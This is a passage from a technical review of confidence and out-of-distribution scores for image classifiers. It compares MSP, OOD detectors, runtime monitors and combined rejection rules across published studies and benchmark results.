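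Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also ran a large comparison, with more favourable results for the learned heads. They trained VGG-13 networks on four datasets with each of the three methods, repeating the training five times, and compared 22 scores. They used statistical tests to find the group of scores that they couldn't distinguish from the best one. For misclassifications, the leading groups consisted mostly of scores computed from the class probabilities, such as MSP and GEN (a kind of generalised entropy), but also included learned confidence scores.

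The results may differ from those in FD-Shifts because MSP and the learned score came from the same network in this comparison, so any harm that the training method did to the classifier affected both. In FD-Shifts, MSP came from a network with ordinary training. The tests show which scores tie, but not how much worse the others are. When the researchers made the tests stricter to allow for the number of comparisons, all the leading groups kept their members, but scores outside a group could no longer count as clearly worse.

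DeVries and Taylor found that their confidence head can learn only from a network that still makes errors in training. In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute SelectiveNet's failings to the same problem. SelectiveNet is a 2019 method whose selection head learns to accept training pictures with a low loss.

According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that one can train a network with SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers, throw away the method's own score, and get better results by using MSP on the same network. Their remedy is to train the head to agree with MSP. They add a penalty to the loss,

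$$\mu\left(g(x) - \left(\max_i p_i(x)\right)^{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where $g(x)$ is the head's score, $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\gamma$ is an adjustable power. They report better selective prediction than with SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, 100 classes of ImageNet, and a dataset of car models. But raising MSP to a positive power doesn't change the order of the pictures, so a head that matched this target perfectly would rank them exactly as MSP does. Any advantage over MSP has to come from the rest of the loss or from a better classifier.

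### Scores designed for OOD detection

In FD-Shifts, OOD scores did best where the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data. The table compares these scores with MSP on equally accurate classifiers. The first two comparisons use convolutional networks. The last two use a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits a picture into patches. Their OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the nearest known class.

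| Training data and score | AUROC for errors, OOD score | AUROC for errors, MSP | AUROC for new classes, OOD score | AUROC for new classes, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest logit | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.6 (SVHN) | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, largest logit | 82.3 | 89.1 | 82.8 (held-back animals) | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 90.4 | 94.9 | 98.3 (TinyImageNet) | 95.3 |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 90.2 | 99.3 (CIFAR-10) | 98.1 |

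In three of the four rows, the score that was better at detecting new classes was worse at detecting errors. On iWildCam, the largest logit was worse at both.

Jaeger and colleagues write that, with one exception, the advantage of OOD scores disappears once new classes resemble the known ones. Their results are more favorable than this suggests, since for vision transformers the Mahalanobis distance had the best AURC in three of the four tests on such classes, though it had the worst in the fourth, iWildCam. On covariate shift, softmax-based scores were usually much better.

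They also show how much the usual OOD test depends on its treatment of misclassified familiar pictures. On iWildCam, they ranked nine scores for a vision transformer by AUROC against the held-back animals. When only correctly classified pictures counted as familiar, the entropy of the softmax probabilities came first and the largest logit, averaged over dropout runs, came eighth. When all familiar pictures counted, as they do in most OOD papers, the largest logit came first and entropy came seventh. The classifier gets roughly three in ten of the familiar pictures wrong, so the ranking depends heavily on whether the misclassified ones count.

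Krumpl and colleagues found the same effect in January 2026 with their 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For three of their 21 scores, they report AUROCs, in percent, for separating correct predictions, misclassifications and OOD images from one another.

| Score | Correct against misclassified | Correct against OOD | Misclassified against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
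| Distance to the nearest training pictures | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| Gram (correlations between internal features) | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Gram had the second-best average rank of all 21 scores at OOD detection, but its error AUROC was 50.03%, about the same as random guessing. A typical ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet pictures wrong. If a system using it rejected the ImageNet pictures with the lowest Gram scores, the model would probably still get about 24% of the rest wrong.

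MSP ranked low at OOD detection, yet of these three scores it was the best at separating correct predictions from OOD pictures. Its overall OOD AUROC is lower because it gives misclassified pictures low scores. By the formula for $A_{\text{all}}$ given earlier, the nearest-neighbour distance's overall AUROC of 87.9% implies that about 23% of the familiar pictures were misclassified, which would put MSP's overall AUROC at about 85%. This calculation is approximate because it combines averages over many networks, but it implies that the nearest-neighbour distance beats MSP in the usual test only because it gives misclassified pictures higher scores relative to OOD pictures than MSP does.

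Methods that change how a model is trained can also improve one kind of detection while harming the other. Outlier Exposure improves OOD detection, but it made misclassifications harder to detect in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### Monitors judged by the errors they discard

In engineering, a runtime monitor is a component that blocks a network's unsafe outputs before they reach the rest of the system. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how safe a system would be if its monitor were a perfect OOD detector.

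The researchers built 54 scenarios from two networks, three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and nine unfamiliar sets. Each scenario mixes a familiar dataset's test pictures with one unfamiliar set. Three of the unfamiliar sets contain new classes, three contain brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contain adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make the network fail. The researchers can easily simulate a perfect OOD detector because they know which set each picture came from.

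On new classes, the perfect detector's median recall of errors was below 93%, and every error it missed was a misclassified familiar picture. Recall was even lower on altered pictures and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

In one of their examples, a ResNet-34 correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, but 55.2% after the researchers tripled the brightness. With 10,000 pictures of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would reject all the bright ones. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors (88%), but miss the 630 on ordinary pictures and discard 5,520 correct answers.

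Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, both on how well they found OOD pictures and on how well they found wrong predictions. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the features of the training pictures and rejects anything outside it, clearly had the highest recall of errors but didn't stand out in the OOD comparison. ReAct's benefit was also clearest in the error comparison. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test data, so a real system would do somewhat worse.

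Using the error label also led to an improvement in one monitor, Outside-the-Box. It normally learns from all the training pictures, including the few that the network still gets wrong after training (127 of 50,000 for the ResNet-34). These pictures tend to be outliers, and each one can stretch a box a long way. When the researchers left them out, the average recall of errors rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. Leaving them out would make no sense for an OOD detector, because they come from the same source as the other training pictures.

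### A rounding fault in the baseline

Many comparisons of newer networks have probably underestimated MSP, because computers round probabilities very close to 1 up to exactly 1. This happens when the largest logit exceeds all the others by more than about 17 with 32-bit numbers, or about 37 with 64-bit numbers.

Rounding matters most for accurate and confident networks. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that 82% of a vision transformer's top probabilities rounded to 1 with 32-bit numbers, compared with 1.5% for a convolutional network. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.9% to 94.4% on BREEDS. The convolutional network's results hardly changed.

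This is enough to reverse a comparison. On the CIFAR-10 transformer, error AUROC was 92.8% for the largest logit and 90.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Both would have beaten MSP computed with 32-bit numbers, but they lose to MSP computed with 64-bit numbers. In the 32-bit format, a new score can therefore appear to contain information that MSP lacks when its only advantage is that it avoids the rounding.

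Storing the logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space makes the fault worse, and the transformer's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.3% as a result. The researchers recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or first dividing them by a temperature, which shrinks the gaps between them.

### Attempts to improve on MSP

Even with correct rounding, MSP often detects errors poorly when the data change. In FD-Shifts, moving the convolutional CAMELYON classifier to a new hospital more than quadrupled its error rate, as accuracy fell from 94.0% to 73.9%, and reduced MSP's error AUROC from 89.2% to 71.2%. On unseen varieties of the BREEDS categories, the error AUROC fell from 93.8% to 78.0%.

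In October 2026, Shin and Kim proposed a score called CANARY to catch errors that MSP misses. They argue that earlier scores based on a network's features add little to MSP because they mostly measure how clearly a picture belongs to one class, which MSP already reflects. CANARY removes that part of the features and uses what is left:

1. It takes the features of all correctly classified training pictures, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes those directions. What remains of each picture's features is its residual.
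2. For a new picture, it measures the distance from the picture's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training pictures of the predicted class. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class.
3. It converts this distance and MSP into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, by comparing them with the values for correctly classified validation pictures.
4. It combines the two as $w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on familiar validation pictures.

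CANARY needs no retraining or OOD images. Shin and Kim tested it on ImageNet classifiers under 77 covariate shifts: 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, one set of natural photographs that are especially difficult for classifiers, and one set of drawings and other renditions. The table gives averages for three of their five main networks, with excess AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | Error AUROC, MSP | Error AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, CANARY |
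|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 85.45 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31 | 85.76 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18 | 84.06 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

CANARY improved on MSP's error AUROC by less than one percentage point on each network, and by less than 0.1 points on the ViT. Excess AURC, which gives confident errors the most weight, fell by 11% on EfficientNet but by less than 1% on the ViT. Over the five networks, CANARY matched or improved MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests, and its largest loss in error AUROC was 0.02 points. It rarely did worse than MSP partly because the validation step gave MSP between 70% and 95% of the weight. The gains were largest on the natural photographs and renditions, and on networks whose MSP was weak.

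Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, all of which work on a finished classifier. They didn't include a trained confidence head, so it remains unknown whether CANARY would beat ConfidNet. Several of the OOD scores did very badly at detecting errors. On the ViT, the Mahalanobis distance had an error AUROC of 42%, meaning it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. On ConvNeXt it reached 81%, still below MSP.

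CIFAR-100 was an exception, with fDBD coming first on two networks. This OOD score is based on how far a picture's features lie from the boundaries between classes. On a ResNet-18, its average error AUROC under corruption was 80.1%, against 79.2% for MSP and 79.6% for CANARY. On the ImageNet ViT, however, fDBD trailed MSP by almost four points. An OOD score can therefore beat MSP at catching errors, but users have to test it on their own network.

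CANARY can't detect every confident error. If a changed picture has features that are entirely typical of the wrong class, its residual looks normal too.

Another approach is to check how much a prediction changes when the image is altered slightly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests this with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression. Its consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the top probability moves.

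On unaltered test data, the consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting misclassifications in every family of networks. On convolutional networks with frozen features, its error AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among high-confidence predictions, where an alternative to MSP would be most useful, the share of unchanged labels detected errors at close to chance level.

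Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. Suppose the network predicts class $a$, and $\gamma$ is the margin between its logit and the second-highest one. A change to the picture shifts the logits by amounts $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_N$. For another class $b$ to overtake $a$, its logit has to gain at least $\gamma$ on that of $a$, so

$$\gamma \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

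Whether a label flips depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. With a margin of 3, for example, the logits must move a total distance of at least 2.1 to flip the label. The original picture already gives the margin, so the test can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of right ones with the same margin. Among predictions with similar margins, the distance the logits moved predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51.5%.

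Consistency helped more when something had distorted the network's confidence. It detected errors better than the margin did on CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted with noise, but not on those with other kinds of corruption. Under a standard adversarial attack, it separated attacked pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%, against 37% for MSP. MSP scored below 50% because the network was usually more confident about the attacked pictures. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but then the attack succeeds much less often.

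## Is detecting unfamiliar inputs a goal in its own right?

Most OOD scores are worse than MSP at catching errors. That matters less to someone who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs for another reason, but Guérin and colleagues see no other reason for a runtime monitor to detect them. They regard OOD detection as an unnecessary proxy for error detection, since researchers can count the errors directly.

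Three of the four later helped write a framework that includes a separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor, using runway detection during landing as an example. One checks the operating conditions that the designers specified, such as weather and position. Another rejects inputs that deviate from the training data, and the third looks for inputs on which the model will fail. But they still describe the purpose of all three as rejecting wrong predictions and want to compare them with the same safety measures, so a separate monitor doesn't automatically need a separate test.

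### New classes and lucky answers

The best defence of the OOD tests of 2017 and 2018 is that a classifier can never label an input of a new class correctly. Guérin and colleagues accept this. If all the unfamiliar pictures in a test show new classes, the outlier label and the error label agree on every one.

The labels differ for familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. These are failures too, but in the tests of ODIN and the confidence head they count as pictures to keep, which the argument from new classes doesn't justify. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) instead separates correct predictions from both kinds of failure. A user who considers new classes more dangerous can give them a larger penalty.

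The outlier label does suit one purpose, deciding what to do with a rejected input. A bear that the classifier mistook for an ape needs a second opinion, while a stream of meerkats may mean that the classifier needs another class. A detector that tells these cases apart has to treat the misclassified bear as familiar, as the 2018 tests do, so it can't also be the detector that rejects the bear in the first place.

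Another defence is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, in which case an error test wrongly rewards the detector for accepting it. The brightened CIFAR-10 pictures of Guérin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Their network's accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they doubled, tripled and quadrupled the brightness. If the network either recognises the object or picks one of the ten classes at random, luck accounts for about 3%, 9% and 18% of these correct answers. Treating all the brightened pictures as OOD would stop the test from rewarding the detector for accepting lucky answers, but it would also count many genuine successes as pictures to reject.

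Lucky guesses by the classifier also matter less when comparing detectors on a large test set. If no detector can tell the pictures in a group apart and the classifier guesses a tenth of them correctly, every detector's score drops by about the same amount.

The argument is stronger for answers that are right for a bad reason and may not stay right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, separates monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal representation. It proposes a monitor of the third kind, which discards a prediction if the representation lacks the meaningful features that the final part of the model relies on, even if the picture looks valid and the output is confident. Testing such a monitor requires labels for the features behind each answer,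 which neither the error label nor the name of the source dataset provides.

### Drift and tasks without a classifier

True labels often arrive late, so a hospital may want to know whether its scans have changed before it can measure any loss of accuracy. Guérin and colleagues mention this use of OOD detection, but they point out that drift is a property of a set of inputs and that most OOD papers study individual inputs.

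The difference is large. Suppose that the scores of familiar and changed pictures follow bell curves of equal width, and that the OOD AUROC for single pictures is $A$. If someone averages the scores over batches of $n$ pictures, the AUROC for telling changed batches from unchanged ones is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score with a poor AUROC of 0.6 for single pictures reaches 0.994 with batches of 100. If only one picture in ten has changed, it takes batches of about 10,000 to do as well.

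A fair test of drift detection would therefore need three things that mixing CIFAR-10 with house numbers doesn't provide: batches from a slowly changing source, a count of false alarms while nothing changes, and a way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift. The altered X-ray features that set off a monitor without changing any prediction are an example of harmless drift.

Operating conditions can justify a refusal even when the system's answer would be correct. For example, a landing system that nobody has approved for fog shouldn't guide a plane in fog. But the system's specification determines which conditions are acceptable. Dario and colleagues note that an input can lie outside the training distribution and still be within the specified conditions, so an image's source is a poor guide to whether the system should refuse it.

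Finally, some tasks have no classifier. A factory may want to find defective parts but have pictures only of good ones. There are no predictions to check, so the only available label is whether a part is an outlier. This justifies OOD tests in general, but it doesn't fit the methods from 2017 and 2018 well, since MSP, ODIN, Lee and colleagues' training method and the confidence head all need a classifier trained on labelled classes. For the factory's problem, one would compare them with methods that need no class labels.

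### Do classifiers' scores detect unfamiliar inputs?

Li and colleagues make the opposite criticism of OOD detectors in their 2025 critique, arguing that scores from a supervised classifier are unsuited even to OOD detection. These scores don't measure the chance that an input comes from a different source. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, and scores based on features measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training.

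To demonstrate the problem with features, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. If a dog and a cat have the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the dog, whether the score is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors.

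Li and colleagues estimated the size of this error for networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. They call this "oracle" classifier's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible. The term is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant directions in the features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. These directions differed between sources of unfamiliar pictures, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

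Scores based on logits fail in two ways. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is rightly low. The scores separated these familiar pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also make confident predictions on some unfamiliar pictures. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD pictures on average at the usual threshold.

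Not all of these failures would harm a user. In one example, a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI, a different dataset, which is no better than chance as OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model mislabels it.

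Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, larger models and more training data. These models have richer features and do better, but progress was slow on new classes that resemble ImageNet's. Even with ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers so that it would be unsure about a wide range of pictures. This improved its detection of most new classes, though not of MNIST digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures with covariate shift, which are changed pictures of known classes that a good classifier could still label correctly.

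Adding an "unfamiliar" class helped only with pictures similar to that class's training examples. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar class. It then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Li and colleagues object to the seemingly more natural choice of a generative model, which learns what the training data look like without using labels. They argue that a low density under the familiar source isn't the same as a high ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a curve of the same width centred on 2. If the standard deviation is 1 and the score is the density under a fitted bell curve, a perfect fit has an OOD AUROC of 85.5%, because it also rejects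 familiar numbers far below zero. Moving the fitted curve further to the left worsens the fit but raises the AUROC towards 92.1%, the best possible.

These examples show that no such score works for every unfamiliar source, but the scores may still work for many. ODIN's AUROC was above 97% on several pairs of datasets. Li and colleagues nevertheless call the whole approach misspecified. They advise deciding first whether a system should cope with changed inputs or flag them, and developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from elsewhere.

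### Faulty outlier labels

Both defenders and critics of OOD detection rely on outlier labels, and those labels are often wrong. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each dataset that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers, and many showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Pictures showing a known class |
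|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an image happens to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

Such faults penalise good classifiers. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, so its high MSP counted as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

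The faults also limit how well any detector can score. If 57% of the "unfamiliar" pictures show known classes and a detector rightly accepts 95% of those, its false positive rate is about 54% even if it rejects every truly unfamiliar picture. On Species, known objects appeared in more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent false positives. Measures that count misclassifications and new-class inputs together have the same problem, because they treat every answer on these sets as a failure.

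One of Li and colleagues' examples has the same problem. They report that logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had pointed out that this category often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Even if half of the striped pictures showed known classes, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 75%, so these pictures may explain part of the poor result but probably not all of it.

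Familiar and new classes also overlap in the CIFAR tests of 2017 and 2018. TinyImageNet includes several breeds of cat and dog, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each animal. Guérin and colleagues chose their datasets to avoid any such overlap, and they paired TinyImageNet only with house numbers.

Labels in the familiar dataset can also be wrong. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using image searches and a language model's description, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 655 pictures showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators couldn't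 decide on the remaining 980.

The 655 pictures are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they hardly affect an OOD AUROC. They can do more harm in an error test that heavily weights a few confident mistakes. If a classifier calls the barb an electric ray, the test counts that answer as correct.

The pictures make a very hard test set on their own. For EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, the best of 21 detectors accepted 65.0% of them as familiar at the usual threshold. On NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked picture by picture, the best detector accepted 16.9%. The new set is hard partly because people had already mistaken each picture for a known class.

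Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare a picture with written class names. A detector can use such a model by adding names of classes outside the list and rejecting pictures that match the added names better. With names proposed by a language model, the best model still accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar pictures. With the true names of the unfamiliar classes, it accepted only 6%. Its features were therefore good enough to separate most of these pictures, but the detector needed the names of the unfamiliar classes to do so. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that familiar data alone don't determine which features matter.

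### Keeping two scores

If uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, a system can measure each with its own tool. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) did this with recordings of the brain's electrical activity in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. They trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and trained a generative model on the same recordings without the labels.

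To create unfamiliar data, they altered the test recordings in ways that could happen in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate, swapped electrodes or an extra filter. All of these are covariate shifts. Because each altered segment also has an unaltered version, the origin of every input is certain.

Their best OOD score, SITN, uses the generative model, which normally turns random noise into a realistic recording. SITN runs the model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the result looks like the bell-curve noise used in training. Its OOD AUROC ranged from 60% for a mild filter to nearly 100% for a change of reference electrode. MSP's ranged from 38% to 75%, and ODIN's was almost the same.

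On unaltered recordings, MSP was instead the more informative score. Accuracy rose with MSP, except among the very highest scores, where it dropped. SITN provided little information about accuracy, except that the classifier did worse on the most unusual 1% of recordings.

Bomatter and Gouk then built a system that answers only if both scores pass thresholds chosen on unaltered data. The table shows results for unaltered segments, and for a mixture in which half the segments had a sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives accepted errors as a share of all segments in the mixture.

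| Score used to reject | Answered, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Answered, mixture | Accuracy, mixture | Accepted errors, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 27.4% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% | 9.6% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% | 6.9% |

SITN removed almost all the altered segments but hardly any errors on unaltered ones, while MSP did the opposite. The mixture favored SITN, because this alteration was one of those it detected almost perfectly, and the classifier was slightly more confident on the altered segments than on the originals.

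The argument from luck is much stronger here than for the brightened photographs. The accuracies in the table imply that the classifier was right on about 54.5% of the altered segments, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. If it either recognised a segment or guessed at random, about five in six of those correct answers were luck, so rejecting them all lost little of value.

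Bomatter and Gouk say that their results support Li and colleagues, who doubt generative models as well. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues criticise plain likelihood as a score, and SITN uses the generative model in a different way. Plain likelihood did fail badly on some changes. With the strongest low-pass filter its AUROC was 1.6%, which means that the altered recording nearly always received a higher likelihood than the original.

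### One rule for both

With two separate thresholds, a segment that narrowly passes both tests gets an answer, even if the two doubts together would justify a refusal. A combined score can take both into account. Xia and Bouganis proposed one called SIRC, which starts from the chance of error that MSP implies and increases it if the features look unusual:

$$C(x) = -\left(1-\text{MSP}(x)\right)\left(1+e^{-(h(x)-m+3\sigma)/\sigma}\right)$$

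Here $h(x)$ is a feature-based score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar data. For a typical picture the second factor is about 1.05, so the product depends almost entirely on MSP. The factor rises to 2 when $h(x)$ is three standard deviations below the mean, and to about 21 when it is six below.

One test of SIRC used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and nine sources of unfamiliar images. MSP separated correct predictions from misclassifications with an AUROC of 90.4%, and from OOD images with an average AUROC of 91.0%. ViM raised the OOD average to 92.3% but lowered the AUROC for misclassifications to 80.6%. One version of SIRC averaged 92.6% on OOD images, and its AUROC for misclassifications was less than 0.2 points below MSP's.

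However, if MSP is exactly 1, SIRC's first factor is zero, and the picture gets the highest possible score no matter how strange its features are. For example, a network trained without any 9s may classify a 9 as a 4 with an MSP of 1.

The optimal score given earlier, $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, avoids this by adding the chance of error and a multiple of the density ratio. If the network's probabilities are the true ones, a threshold of $\lambda$ on this score means rejecting when

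$$\text{MSP}(x) < 1 - \lambda + \mu\,g(x)$$

Narasimhan and colleagues describe the rule as MSP with a threshold that varies by input. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an ordinary picture needs an MSP of about 0.8. A picture with a density ratio of 10 needs 0.9, and one with a ratio above 20 is rejected whatever its MSP.

In 2023, Franc and colleagues showed that the rule has the same form whether the user sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, limits the share of familiar inputs rejected and of OOD inputs accepted, or requires a certain precision and recall. On artificial data, they required a detector to keep at least 70% of familiar inputs and accept at most 20% of OOD ones. A detector using only the chance of error couldn't meet these limits. With the density ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs were misclassified, and the best combination of the two reduced this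 to 13.3%.

The goal still affects which inputs the system rejects first. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If the system must keep at least a share $t$ of familiar inputs, then

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}$$

This formula doesn't include the share of OOD inputs in the stream. That is convenient because the share is usually unknown, but it also means the rule ignores how rare OOD inputs are. In the earlier table of four pictures, the ambiguous digit was much more likely to be a failure than the oddly drawn 1. With $t$ at 0.9, this rule still rejects the 1 first when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the order changes only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.05.

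$g(x)$ also has to be estimated. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that no method that learns only from familiar data, however much it has, can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible unfamiliar source. The result covers generative models as well as classifiers, and it makes part of Li and colleagues' complaint precise. A method can still work well on particular sources if its assumptions happen to suit them.

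Their solution, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use. If a share $\pi$ of these are OOD, the ratio of their density to that of the training inputs is

$$\frac{p_{\text{recorded}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = 1-\pi+\pi\,g(x)$$

This ratio rises with $g(x)$, so a network trained to tell recorded inputs from training inputs learns to rank pictures by how unfamiliar they are. Nobody has to label the recorded inputs or guess what they will contain. In the experiments, POSCOD did better than SIRC and existing OOD detectors on the combined task. But it can't protect a system on its first day of use, and if a new kind of unfamiliar input appears later, someone has to record examples and train the network again.
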